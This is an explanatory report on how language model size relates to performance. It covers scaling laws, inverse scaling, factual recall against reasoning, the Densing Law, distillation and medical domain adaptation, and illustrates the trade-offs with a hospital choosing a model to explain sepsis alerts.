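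The same thing could happen with explanations. If a doctor accepted a sepsis explanation only when it covered all nine of the clinicians' considerations correctly, small improvements on each could suddenly increase the number of acceptable explanations. If she instead gave a mark for each consideration, her scores would rise gradually.

The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump, however. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU with two continuous measures: the probability a model gave to the correct option, and a standard measure of how far its probabilities were from the truth. On both, improvement still began at a loss of about 2.2. Lourie and colleagues also note that changing the metric removes some breakthroughs but not others.

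*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) takes the newest approach, which is to make the questions easier by giving models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some words blanked out. With enough help, even models that had scored close to zero got some questions right, and scores rose smoothly both with more help and with larger models. The team fitted one formula to both trends, then set the amount of help to zero to predict how a larger model would do unaided. On three benchmarks, two of mathematics and one of very difficult questions from many fields, the median prediction error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law.

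In this work, parameter count alone can serve as the measure of scale. Size therefore predicts scores within a family of models trained in the same way, provided someone has first tested the smaller models on the same task. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every question.

### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task, is harder to attribute to small models failing at hard tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues collected examples in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, called hindsight neglect, a person takes a bet with, say, a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The model must judge whether the bet was a good decision, which it wasn't. The prompt begins with examples in which every good bet won and every bad one lost. Larger models were more likely to pick up this pattern and judge the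 bet by its outcome. A model with the same weakness might call a reckless treatment a good decision because the patient survived.

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did well on hindsight neglect, a task on which its earlier models had got worse with size. Researchers have found the same U-shape on other tasks, where scores fall as models grow and then recover. On these tasks, a forecast based on small models would have wrongly predicted that larger models would keep getting worse.

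More recent models still show inverse scaling on a minority of questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which small models did better than large ones, averaging 66.1% compared with 41.5%. The models included versions of Llama with up to 405 billion parameters. The problems made up 4% to 11% of each benchmark. The researchers selected them because small models did better on them, so the 25-point gap probably overstates the effect, and it doesn't measure performance on the other 89% to 96% of problems.

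Reasoning before answering seems to help larger models on the types of question where smaller models had beaten them. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) retested 375 such cases, using models that read both images and text. When both models reasoned step by step, the smaller one kept a clear lead in 96 cases and the larger one took the lead in 101. The larger models also correctly answered 43.5% of the questions they had lost when answering directly.

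### Better predictions need more than size

Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice. They point out that neural networks were once very hard to train, until researchers learned how to set them up, and suggest that scaling laws may become more reliable in the same way. A later paper by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), *Small-Scale Experiments*, partly supports this. Small models are very sensitive to their training settings. When the team tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable scaling law for loss, but with 256 they found an accurate one. Some of the irregularity in earlier studies may therefore come from badly tuned small models.

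Another approach leaves the loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method compounds its errors, because any mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. In 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, they predicted accuracy directly from training compute:

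−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%. The team tested the predictions on models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than the models used for fitting. The average relative error was about 2%, compared with 6% to 7% for two versions of the two-step method.

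These results hold only within a single mixture of training text, and only once models have enough compute to do clearly better than guessing. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions rose with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Extra compute might help just as little in a specialist field that is rare in the training text.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace simple formulas with a small neural network that predicts how another model's scores will change during training. They trained it on data from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. On 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-shaped curve from the loss to the score.

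The researchers gave the logistic laws an advantage by supplying the true future loss instead of a prediction of it. Even so, the laws' predictions on MMLU were off by 3.6 points, hardly better than always guessing the average score of the earlier runs, which was off by 3.9. The neural network was off by 2.0. It also gives a range with each prediction, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

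To make a prediction, the network needs three things:

- the model's scores on the task during the first 20% of its training
- the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to each of about 256,000 tokens of validation text
- the amount of further training to predict for.

Hu and colleagues left out the model's parameter count and chose inputs that don't depend on scale, so that the network could make predictions for models much larger than those it was trained on. About 90% of the network's advantage over the logistic laws came from the early scores, and most of the rest came from the token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the early scores gave no benefit.

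This method can help a developer decide whether to continue an expensive training run. It can't help a hospital that knows only that one model is ten times larger than the other, because the hospital doesn't have scores from the first fifth of training. If the hospital had a good set of sepsis questions, it could test both finished models on them.

### From short answers to explanations

Nearly all the tasks in these studies have short answers that a program can check. The model picks an option, gives a number or a name, or writes code that must pass tests. Hu and colleagues studied only multiple-choice tasks, and they warn that tasks in which the model writes freely may scale differently. Gadre and colleagues say that benchmark scores are only a stand-in for real users' experience.

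A sepsis explanation has no answer key of that kind. Good explanations can share hardly any words, and two doctors may mark the same explanation differently. The score therefore depends on the markers and their instructions as well as on the model, and we have already seen that changing the number of answer options can alter a trend. To fit even the simplest formula in this section, researchers would need clinicians to mark sepsis explanations from a series of models trained on the same text.

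## Does size matter more for factual recall than for reasoning?

Benchmarks such as MMLU mix questions that require a model to recall a particular fact with questions it can answer by reasoning. Larger models tend to do better on both. But newer training methods have made small models much better at reasoning and hardly any better at recalling rare facts. The hospital's choice between its two models therefore depends partly on whether its explanations need recall or reasoning.

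### Facts that a model has to store

An experiment with invented people illustrates the difference between recalling a fact and working it out. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies that gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and working city. A program chose the first five at random, but the working city was always the site of the employer's headquarters. A model that has learned where each of the 263 employers is based can therefore work out anyone's working city from their employer. Nothing else in the biography reveals the birth date, so the model has to store it separately for every person. With 67,200 possible dates, this takes about 16 bits per person, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

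Many skills use a general procedure that also works on new cases. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can add two numbers without having seen that sum before. Similarly, a model that has learned to compare a reading with a threshold can do so for any patient. Better training may make such a procedure more compact, so that a smaller model can perform it equally well, but no training method can shorten a list of random dates.

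### Two to four bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store by training models of different sizes on random biographical details for varying numbers of people, up to 20 million. They used each model's accuracy in predicting those details to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. Well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. One person's details contain about 47 bits, so storing them requires roughly 24 parameters.

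Morris and colleagues trained language models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how many fewer bits it took to store the strings with the trained model's help. This saving grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter at double the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

The commonly quoted range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter comes from these two experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can use to answer questions, while Morris and colleagues counted everything it retained. The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small models memorising random labels.

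At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Real models of that size still get many Wikipedia facts wrong, and the biography experiments suggest some reasons:

- Models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit.
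- Useless text takes up room. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell to a twentieth. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the loss to a half.
- Compressing the finished model to 4 bits per parameter cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, although compressing it to 8 bits did no harm. A hospital that compresses a model heavily to fit cheaper hardware might therefore lose some of the facts it is paying for.

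### The long tail

Most facts appear in only a few documents, and researchers call these long-tail facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

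The evidence suggests that models do worse on obscure subjects because they saw fewer relevant documents in training, not because the questions are harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many.

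Larger models did better on rare facts, but the gains were slow. Within the BLOOM family, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, almost six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. Adding more web text didn't look promising either, because different text collections tend to cover the same facts poorly.

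That extrapolation now looks too pessimistic, at least about whether models store the facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When asked about the facts in other ways, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of them if they answered without reasoning first. For example, a model might have stored the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which band played its first gig there.

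Models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Calderon and colleagues also found that larger models store more but aren't necessarily better at recalling what they have stored. Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers tend to prioritise it in training. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their research review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that failures on rare and field-specific knowledge persist despite scaling.

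### A test of 93 open-weight models

The broadest evidence on size and recall comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* by Bojie Li (2026), a different Li from the co-author of the biography experiments. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence's reanalysis of an earlier version, gives examples that include the capital of Portugal (first tier), the composer of the ballet *Giselle* (second) and the founding date of National Pingtung University of Education (fourth). Many of the hardest questions ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist, along with a paper, colleague or institution to prove that the model isn't guessing.

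Li tried to exclude anything a model could work out. A founding year is partly guessable, since it probably lies between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right year still takes about 9 bits of information. Li used six models of increasing size to set the boundaries between tiers. For example, a question belongs in the fourth tier if a model with 235 billion parameters gets it right and one with 32 billion gets it wrong. Li later dropped 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared a name.

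The final score is the average of the seven tier scores, with no marks for a wrong answer or a refusal. For 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores followed a straight line:

score = 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15.9 percentage points, so a doubling adds about 4.8. Differences in size account for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

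The gain from model size depends heavily on how obscure the facts are. A tenfold increase in size adds 7 points in the first tier, where even small models do well, and 30 points in the fourth. It adds only 2 points in the seventh tier, because even the largest open-weight models answer few of its questions correctly.

Li kept a question in the test only if the larger of the six boundary models tended to get it right and the smaller ones tended to get it wrong, so some relationship between size and score was inevitable. However, SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled for other purposes, gives an R² of 0.90. That result covers only ten models, but it suggests that the relationship isn't just a product of Li's selection.

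Individual models can also lie far from the line. Nvidia's version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored about as well as the line predicts for 490 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion but scored like a model with 18 billion, perhaps because its post-training taught it to decline more questions. (Li also uses the line to estimate the sizes of closed models, which is a much less certain exercise.)

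### Total parameters and recall

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts recall better than active parameter count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those the model rarely uses. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters for each token, but a dense model's capacity was only 1.3 times as large. Benjamin and Lawrence note that the gap between the two R² values probably exaggerates the difference, because most of the active counts fall within a narrow range.

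Li's line predicts that DeepSeek-V4-Flash will score about 15 points higher on recall than the largest Gemma 4 model because Flash has more total parameters, even though it has fewer active ones. This partly settles the earlier comparison between the two models. If a vendor tells the hospital that its model is ten times larger, total parameters are the relevant count for rare facts.

### The Densing Law

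While recall rises steadily with size, scores on many other tests have risen quickly without any increase in size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this with capability density, which is how well a model performs relative to its parameter count:

capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. The team estimated it in the usual two steps, from size to loss and then from loss to score. A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3 (6 divided by 2).

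Xiao and colleagues compared 29 open-weight models on five benchmarks of exam questions, logic, mathematics and coding. The highest density achieved to date, meaning capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, summarises an updated analysis of 51 models, which found a doubling time of about 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, the best new model can match the scores of the best model from a year earlier with about one-eleventh as many parameters.

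Some of this gain comes from more training data. The reference models' predicted scores assume training on a trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion can have a high density even if its design and methods are no better. Developers have greatly increased the number of training tokens per parameter. The Densing Law therefore describes the performance available at a given size, but doesn't isolate the effect of better methods.

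### A doubling in size or a year of progress?

If the Densing Law applied to rare facts, newer models should do much better on Li's test than older ones of the same size. Li checked this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The law predicts a gain of about 1.29 points a month at fixed size, but the actual gain was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence found a similarly flat trend in the earlier version, whichever models and scoring rules they used.

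Li made the same comparison for several standard benchmarks. Scores improved by far the fastest on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The yearly figures below are twelve times Li's monthly estimates.

| Test | What it mostly tests | Gain per year at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.4 points |
| Li's knowledge questions | Facts of increasing obscurity | 1.1 to 1.6 points, depending on the set of models |
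| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 10 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Science reasoning | 24 points |

Doubling a model's size adds about 4.8 points on recall. A year of newer releases adds at most a third of that, about the same gain as making a model 17% to 25% larger. On GPQA Diamond, a year adds about 24 points without any increase in size. A model ten times larger should therefore score about 14 points higher on Li's test than one released a year later, but on the kinds of benchmark behind the Densing Law, the newer model could match the larger one.

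These comparisons are only approximate. The GPQA scores come from developers' announcements for 30 models, and developers choose which results to publish. Many of the newer models also reason at length before answering, so longer answers may account for some of the gain of 24 points a year. That rate can't last, because the maximum score is 100. The Densing Law also tracks the best model at each date, while Li's trend is an average over all the models.

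The flat trend in recall is also a little surprising, because newer models train on far more text per parameter, and in the biography experiments more exposures to a fact led to better storage. Much of the added text may be mathematics, code and other material that contains few rare facts. Or newer models may refuse to answer more often when unsure, in which case their scores might understate how many facts they have stored.

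Different skills may need different balances of model size and training data. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill capacity-hungry if, for a fixed amount of training compute, it does best with more parameters than the usual optimum, and data-hungry if it does best with more training text. If recalling rare facts were capacity-hungry, we would expect results like Li's.

### How a small model overtakes a larger one

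Distillation is one of the main ways to make a small model reason well. A developer has a strong model solve many problems and write out its reasoning, then trains a smaller model to produce the same text. The solutions contain thousands of examples of how to split up a problem, check a step or abandon a bad approach, and the small model can apply the same methods to new problems. But an obscure fact in one of the solutions helps only with questions about that fact, and distillation doesn't pass on facts that appear in none of them.

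Distilled models may be less capable than their scores suggest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues found that distilled or pruned models (pruning removes some of a model's parameters) usually had a lower capability density than the models they came from. These findings are consistent with the overall trend, because a distilled model can be weaker for its size than the new model it came from and still beat an older one many times larger.

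Post-training with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code can also improve reasoning without adding parameters. It makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, so the model can learn to use its existing knowledge and skills more effectively.

A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, so longer reasoning adds computation at the time of use. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step, which lets it split a problem too long for one step into a series of short ones. A small model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning may therefore solve a problem that a larger model gets wrong when it answers without reasoning first.

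### Why reasoning adds little to recall

Recalling most obscure facts involves no intermediate steps that a model could write down. Li compared 30 pairs, each the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the average score by only 2.3 points, about half as much as doubling the model's size. It helped most in the third and fourth tiers and made no difference in the seventh, probably because the models had never stored those facts.

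Individual models differed widely from the average. Reasoning improved the score in 18 of the 30 pairs, and the effects ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most, more than the line predicts from a tenfold increase in size. Li attributes many of the losses to models that refused more questions when they reasoned first.

Reasoning helps more when a model has stored a fact but can't easily recall it. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. If a model fails to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts, reasoning could raise its score by 10 to 20 points. This is much larger than Li's average gain, partly because the strongest models had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in Calderon's tests, while many of Li's harder questions concern facts that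 few models have learned.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how reasoning could help a model answer simple factual questions. They first replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, even this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra tokens apparently gave the model more computation to find the answer.

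Real reasoning helped more than the repeated sentence. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit, so recalling one fact seems to help a model recall related ones. But a model may invent some of these facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

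*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, retrieve the facts they have stored as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve this. Such training would help only with facts the model has already stored.

### What gets written about gets learned

Besides size, the main influence on whether a model knows a fact is how often the training text states that fact, which matters more than how famous its subject is. Li studied this for places and institutions, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how much people write about them in English. Across 78 questions, page views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. The number of languages in which Wikipedia covers the subject, which is closer to a measure of fame, explained nothing further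 after controlling for page views.

Even a famous subject can have little-known details. People mention a well-known bridge by name thousands of times but seldom say when it opened. Among the most prominent subjects, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year only 47% of the time. Models gave the correct founding year for academic journals more often than the journals' prominence would suggest. Li thinks this is because citations and bibliographies are full of journal names and dates. Models were much less accurate on the founding years of towns, which may appear only in the history section of a single web page.

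Models recognised highly cited computer scientists more often, but citations and a similar measure together explained only about 35% of the differences in recognition. After Li allowed for citations, models recognised researchers with distinctive names 45% of the time, compared with 23% for those with common East Asian names. Models were especially likely to recognise people who had created a widely used tool, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names.

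Something similar may happen in medicine. Textbooks, lecture notes and exam guides all repeat the usual thresholds for sepsis, so even a fairly small model may learn them, but it may miss a warning that appears in only a few case reports. However, Li's questions concern institutions, places, culture and computer scientists, so the exact figures may not hold for medical facts.

### Two patients

Suppose a 45-year-old man arrives confused and breathing fast. A bedside analyser gives his blood lactate as 14 millimoles per litre, which would suggest severe sepsis, but the main laboratory reports 2. He has drunk antifreeze. The body converts its main ingredient, ethylene glycol, into glycolic acid, which some bedside analysers misread as lactate. To explain the two readings, a model needs to know about this error. A model that is good at chemistry might suspect it, because glycolic and lactic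 acid are similar, but it can't work out from the patient's record which analysers are affected.

For this patient, a model with ten times as many total parameters is more likely to recall the fact, but how much more likely depends on how often people have written about it. In Li's test, the gain was 30 points for moderately obscure facts and 2 points for the most obscure. Reasoning for longer might help if the model has stored the fact. A newer release of the same size probably wouldn't help much. The hospital could also give the model a document that describes the error.

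Suppose the hospital supplies the clinicians' thresholds along with the record of the 72-year-old woman from the start of the report. The model has to compare her age and readings with the thresholds, count her signs of body-wide inflammation and use these findings to argue that she is at high risk. It is given every fact it needs, so a small recent model may well do this better than a much larger old one.

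The hospital's doctors could review some past alerts to check whether the record and the hospital's guidelines contained everything a good explanation needed. If they usually did, the hospital has little reason to pay for a model just because it is larger. Cases are harder when something is missing and nobody has noticed. A small model that reasons well, if given the man's bedside reading but no laboratory result, could accept the lactate of 14 and write a clear, logical explanation of why he has sepsis.

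## Can training text or documents from the field replace size?

A small model that lacks a medical fact can get it without being made larger. The developer can train it on more medical text, or the hospital can give it the relevant document along with the patient's record. Vendors may call a model "medical" after any of four remedies, though each changes something different.

| Remedy | What someone does | What changes |
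|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on field text | The developer mixes medical text into the general text from the start | All the parameters |
| Continued pretraining | The developer takes a finished general model and goes on training it to predict the next token, now largely on medical text | All the parameters, starting from the general model's values |
| Fine-tuning on examples | The developer or the hospital trains the model on examples of the task, such as patient records paired with good explanations | Some or all of the parameters, or a small set added to them |
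| Retrieval | A search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt | Only the input |

Retrieval is the easiest of the four methods to keep up to date. When a sepsis guideline changes, the hospital can replace the document the same day, whereas the other three methods require retraining the model. But retrieval works only if the search finds the right passage.

### Field text from the start of training

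The clearest test of whether field text can replace parameters comes from *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in the answer. The team pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. For some models, all the tokens were general text. For others, up to 5% came from one specialist field (chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs). Each field's dataset had only about 300 million tokens, so at 5% it was repeated about 33 times. The team then trained every model further on the field text alone.

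Early exposure reduced the final loss on unseen field text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These gains are small, but the gain from a larger model is also small. The team also trained a three-billion-parameter model that saw the field text only in the final round. On proofs, early exposure closed 133% of the gap between the small and large models, so the small model overtook the large one. It closed 81% of the gap on music and only 23% on chemistry.

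The team thinks chemistry gained least because ordinary web text already contains a lot of similar material. Medicine is probably closer to chemistry than to music notation, since health advice and research abstracts are common on the web. Clinical notes may be different, because hospitals keep them private.

Timing matters because a model trained only on field text soon starts to memorise it. In these experiments, the loss on unseen field text began to rise after about five passes. When the field text was mixed with general text, the models could train on it for dozens of passes without this problem, and they later forgot less of their general knowledge.

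This remedy is practical for vendors but not for hospitals. The team estimates that the savings from using the small model offset its extra training after about a trillion tokens. A hospital that processed 1,000 alerts a day at 5,000 tokens each would take more than 500 years to reach that total.

### A scaling law for continued pretraining

Continued pretraining costs less because the general model already exists. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting: as training adjusts the parameters to suit medical text, the model gets worse at everything else. Developers therefore mix some general text back in, and they have to decide how much. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, extended the Chinchilla formula to answer this question:

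L = E + A/N^a + B × r^h/D^b + C/(r + ε)^g

N is again the number of parameters, but D now counts only the tokens used in continued pretraining. The new variable, r, is the share of those tokens that come from the kind of text the loss is measured on. The last term raises the loss when r is low, and the small constant ε keeps that term finite when r is zero. The factor r^h makes additional training lower the loss more when r is higher. If r is fixed, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

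Que and colleagues fitted the formula twice for each field, once to the loss on field text and once to the loss on general text. A larger share of medical text means a smaller share of general text, so the two fits together predict how much general ability the model loses for each gain in medicine.

They tested the formula on Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion, 1.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, in six fields that included law, chemistry and medicine. It explained more than 97% of the variation in loss. In one trial, they used it to find the largest share of chemistry text they could include in 10 billion training tokens without raising the 1.8-billion-parameter model's general loss by more than 3%. The result was 92.4%. When they trained the model on that mixture, its general loss rose from 2.86 to 2.94, just inside the limit, and its chemistry loss was 1.729, compared with a predicted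 1.728.

The team also looked for the best mixture when only 5 billion tokens of music text were available. They predicted that 73% music would be best, and confirmed this by training models. The loss at 67% or 80% was only about 1% higher, so getting the share slightly wrong would have done little harm.

The formula implies that text from the field can make up for missing parameters, but only up to a point. Even with unlimited training on medical text alone, the size term A/N^a remains, so a larger model given the same text should still have a lower loss. The formula predicts only loss, as Chinchilla's does.

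How much size matters also depends on the field. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) compares a mathematics dataset very unlike the model's pretraining text with Wikipedia, which was much more similar. More field data helped a lot on mathematics and more parameters helped little, while the reverse was true on Wikipedia. As in DatologyAI's results, field text was the best substitute for size where the general training text covered little of the field.

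Que and colleagues' formula has no term for how long the developer pretrained the general model. In *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (2025), Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues added one, the number of pretraining tokens per parameter. They pretrained models on English and Arabic and adapted them to French. Using models with 15 and 31 pretraining tokens per parameter, they predicted the French loss of models with 279, with an average error of 0.67%, compared with 3.4% for the older formula. Adapting a model to French is not much like adapting it to medicine, so a developer would have to refit the constants for medicine.

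*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) predicts the best learning rate and batch size from the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) predicts the best share of scarce field text in the training mix when the developer has to repeat that text. A formula that treated all tokens as interchangeable failed completely at predicting this share.

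### BloombergGPT and the general models

The best-known attempt to build a specialist model from scratch is BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. According to *FinGPT* (2023), from a rival open-source project, it had about 50 billion parameters and a dataset of 708 billion tokens, and its training cost about $2.67 million. Roughly half the text was financial, and some of it came from Bloomberg's own archives. In *BloombergGPT* (2023), the company reported better results on financial tasks than those of open general models. These included BLOOM, which has more than three times as many parameters, so the financial text did seem to make up for BloombergGPT's smaller size.

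The advantage did not last. Later in 2023, Xianzhi Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on some of the public benchmarks that Bloomberg had used. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, did better than BloombergGPT on most of them, including questions about the figures in company reports.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that lead came from size, because the company has never published GPT-4's parameter count. GPT-4 also had extensive post-training, unlike BloombergGPT. Still, a company deciding whether to build its own model needs to know how soon a general one will overtake it, whatever the reason. *FinGPT* adds that financial markets change so fast that a model like Bloomberg's soon needs expensive retraining.

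### Medical models against the models they came from

In medicine, many teams continued pretraining an open general model on medical papers and guidelines, then reported higher scores on exam questions. Jeong, Garg and colleagues argued in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) that some of these gains came from unfair comparisons. A model's score can change with the wording of the prompt and the worked examples in it, so a prompt that suits the medical model may put the general one at a disadvantage.

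Jeong and colleagues compared each medical model with the general model it was made from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and checked whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Nearly all the medical models failed to improve consistently on the originals. A longer study by the same team, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), again found little consistent benefit.

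The two models in each pair had the same number of parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of the additional medical training. The results were probably disappointing because the general models had already learned from much of the same public text. Training on private clinical notes, or fine-tuning on the exact task a hospital needs done, may still help.

*Measuring the practice of shared-decision making (OPTION12)* (Wit, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three general and two medical open models, all small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, on scoring transcripts of Dutch melanoma consultations. The models used OPTION12, a list of 12 items, each scored on a five-point scale, for judging how far a doctor involves a patient in choosing a treatment. The general models agreed better with human experts. The medical models often invented things or failed to follow the instructions.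 Medical training may have damaged their general abilities, but the study didn't test that explanation.

Even the best model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, agreed only moderately with the experts (a correlation of 0.51). This was a pilot study with only two medical models, and marking a conversation is a different task from explaining a diagnosis. For the same kind of marking, *Prompting is not enough* (2026) favours a small model fine-tuned on consultations that people had already marked over a model that is only prompted. Fine-tuning on examples of the task is much narrower than training on medical text in general.

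### A small medical model against GPT-4o

The strongest claim that a small specialist model can beat a large general one comes from John Snow Labs, a company that sells specialist models. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) compares two of the company's models with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper declares no conflicts of interest, and it describes the doctors who marked the answers as external contractors in one place and employees in another. The doctors didn't know which model had written which answer.

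For summaries of clinical text, the doctors preferred the company's 8-billion-parameter model for factual accuracy in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%. For extracting information from a patient's notes, the figures were 35% and 24%. On open-ended medical questions with no text supplied, the small model led by only five percentage points on accuracy and did not beat GPT-4o on clinical relevance. Kocaman attributes this to GPT-4o's broader knowledge.

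That pattern is believable, even allowing for the commercial interest, because a model that summarises a document is given most of the facts and needs little stored knowledge. But the accuracy results are weak evidence, because the three doctors whose agreement was measured hardly agreed about factual accuracy. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single doctor's judgements scored between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the method. The doctors agreed most about conciseness, and Kocaman notes that the company had trained its models to be brief.

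### Giving the model the right document

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested whether documents narrow the gap between a small model and a large one. Wang and Chen used GPT-4o-mini as the small model and GPT-5 as the large one, though OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either. The questions came from more than 8,500 Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials, and the models had to answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". Wang and Chen then gave the models either the abstract of the correct review, up to three other abstracts from a search of the medical database PubMed, or a random abstract.

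| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60.3% | 67.8% | 7.5 |
| Question and correct abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% | 1.6 |
| Question and PubMed abstracts | 79.9% | 75.2% | −4.7 |
| Question and random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% | 7.0 |

The correct abstract removed most of GPT-5's lead, while a random one left it almost unchanged. The benefit therefore came from the abstract's content rather than from the added text alone.

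However, the GPT-5 scores with abstracts are extrapolations. Wang and Chen gave GPT-5 abstracts for only 500 questions, all of which it had previously got wrong. It answered 79% of them correctly with the right abstract and 23% with the PubMed abstracts. The scores of 93.2% and 75.2% are correct only if GPT-5 would still have correctly answered every question it had previously got right. Both models therefore need a full test before anyone relies on GPT-4o-mini's apparent advantage with PubMed abstracts.

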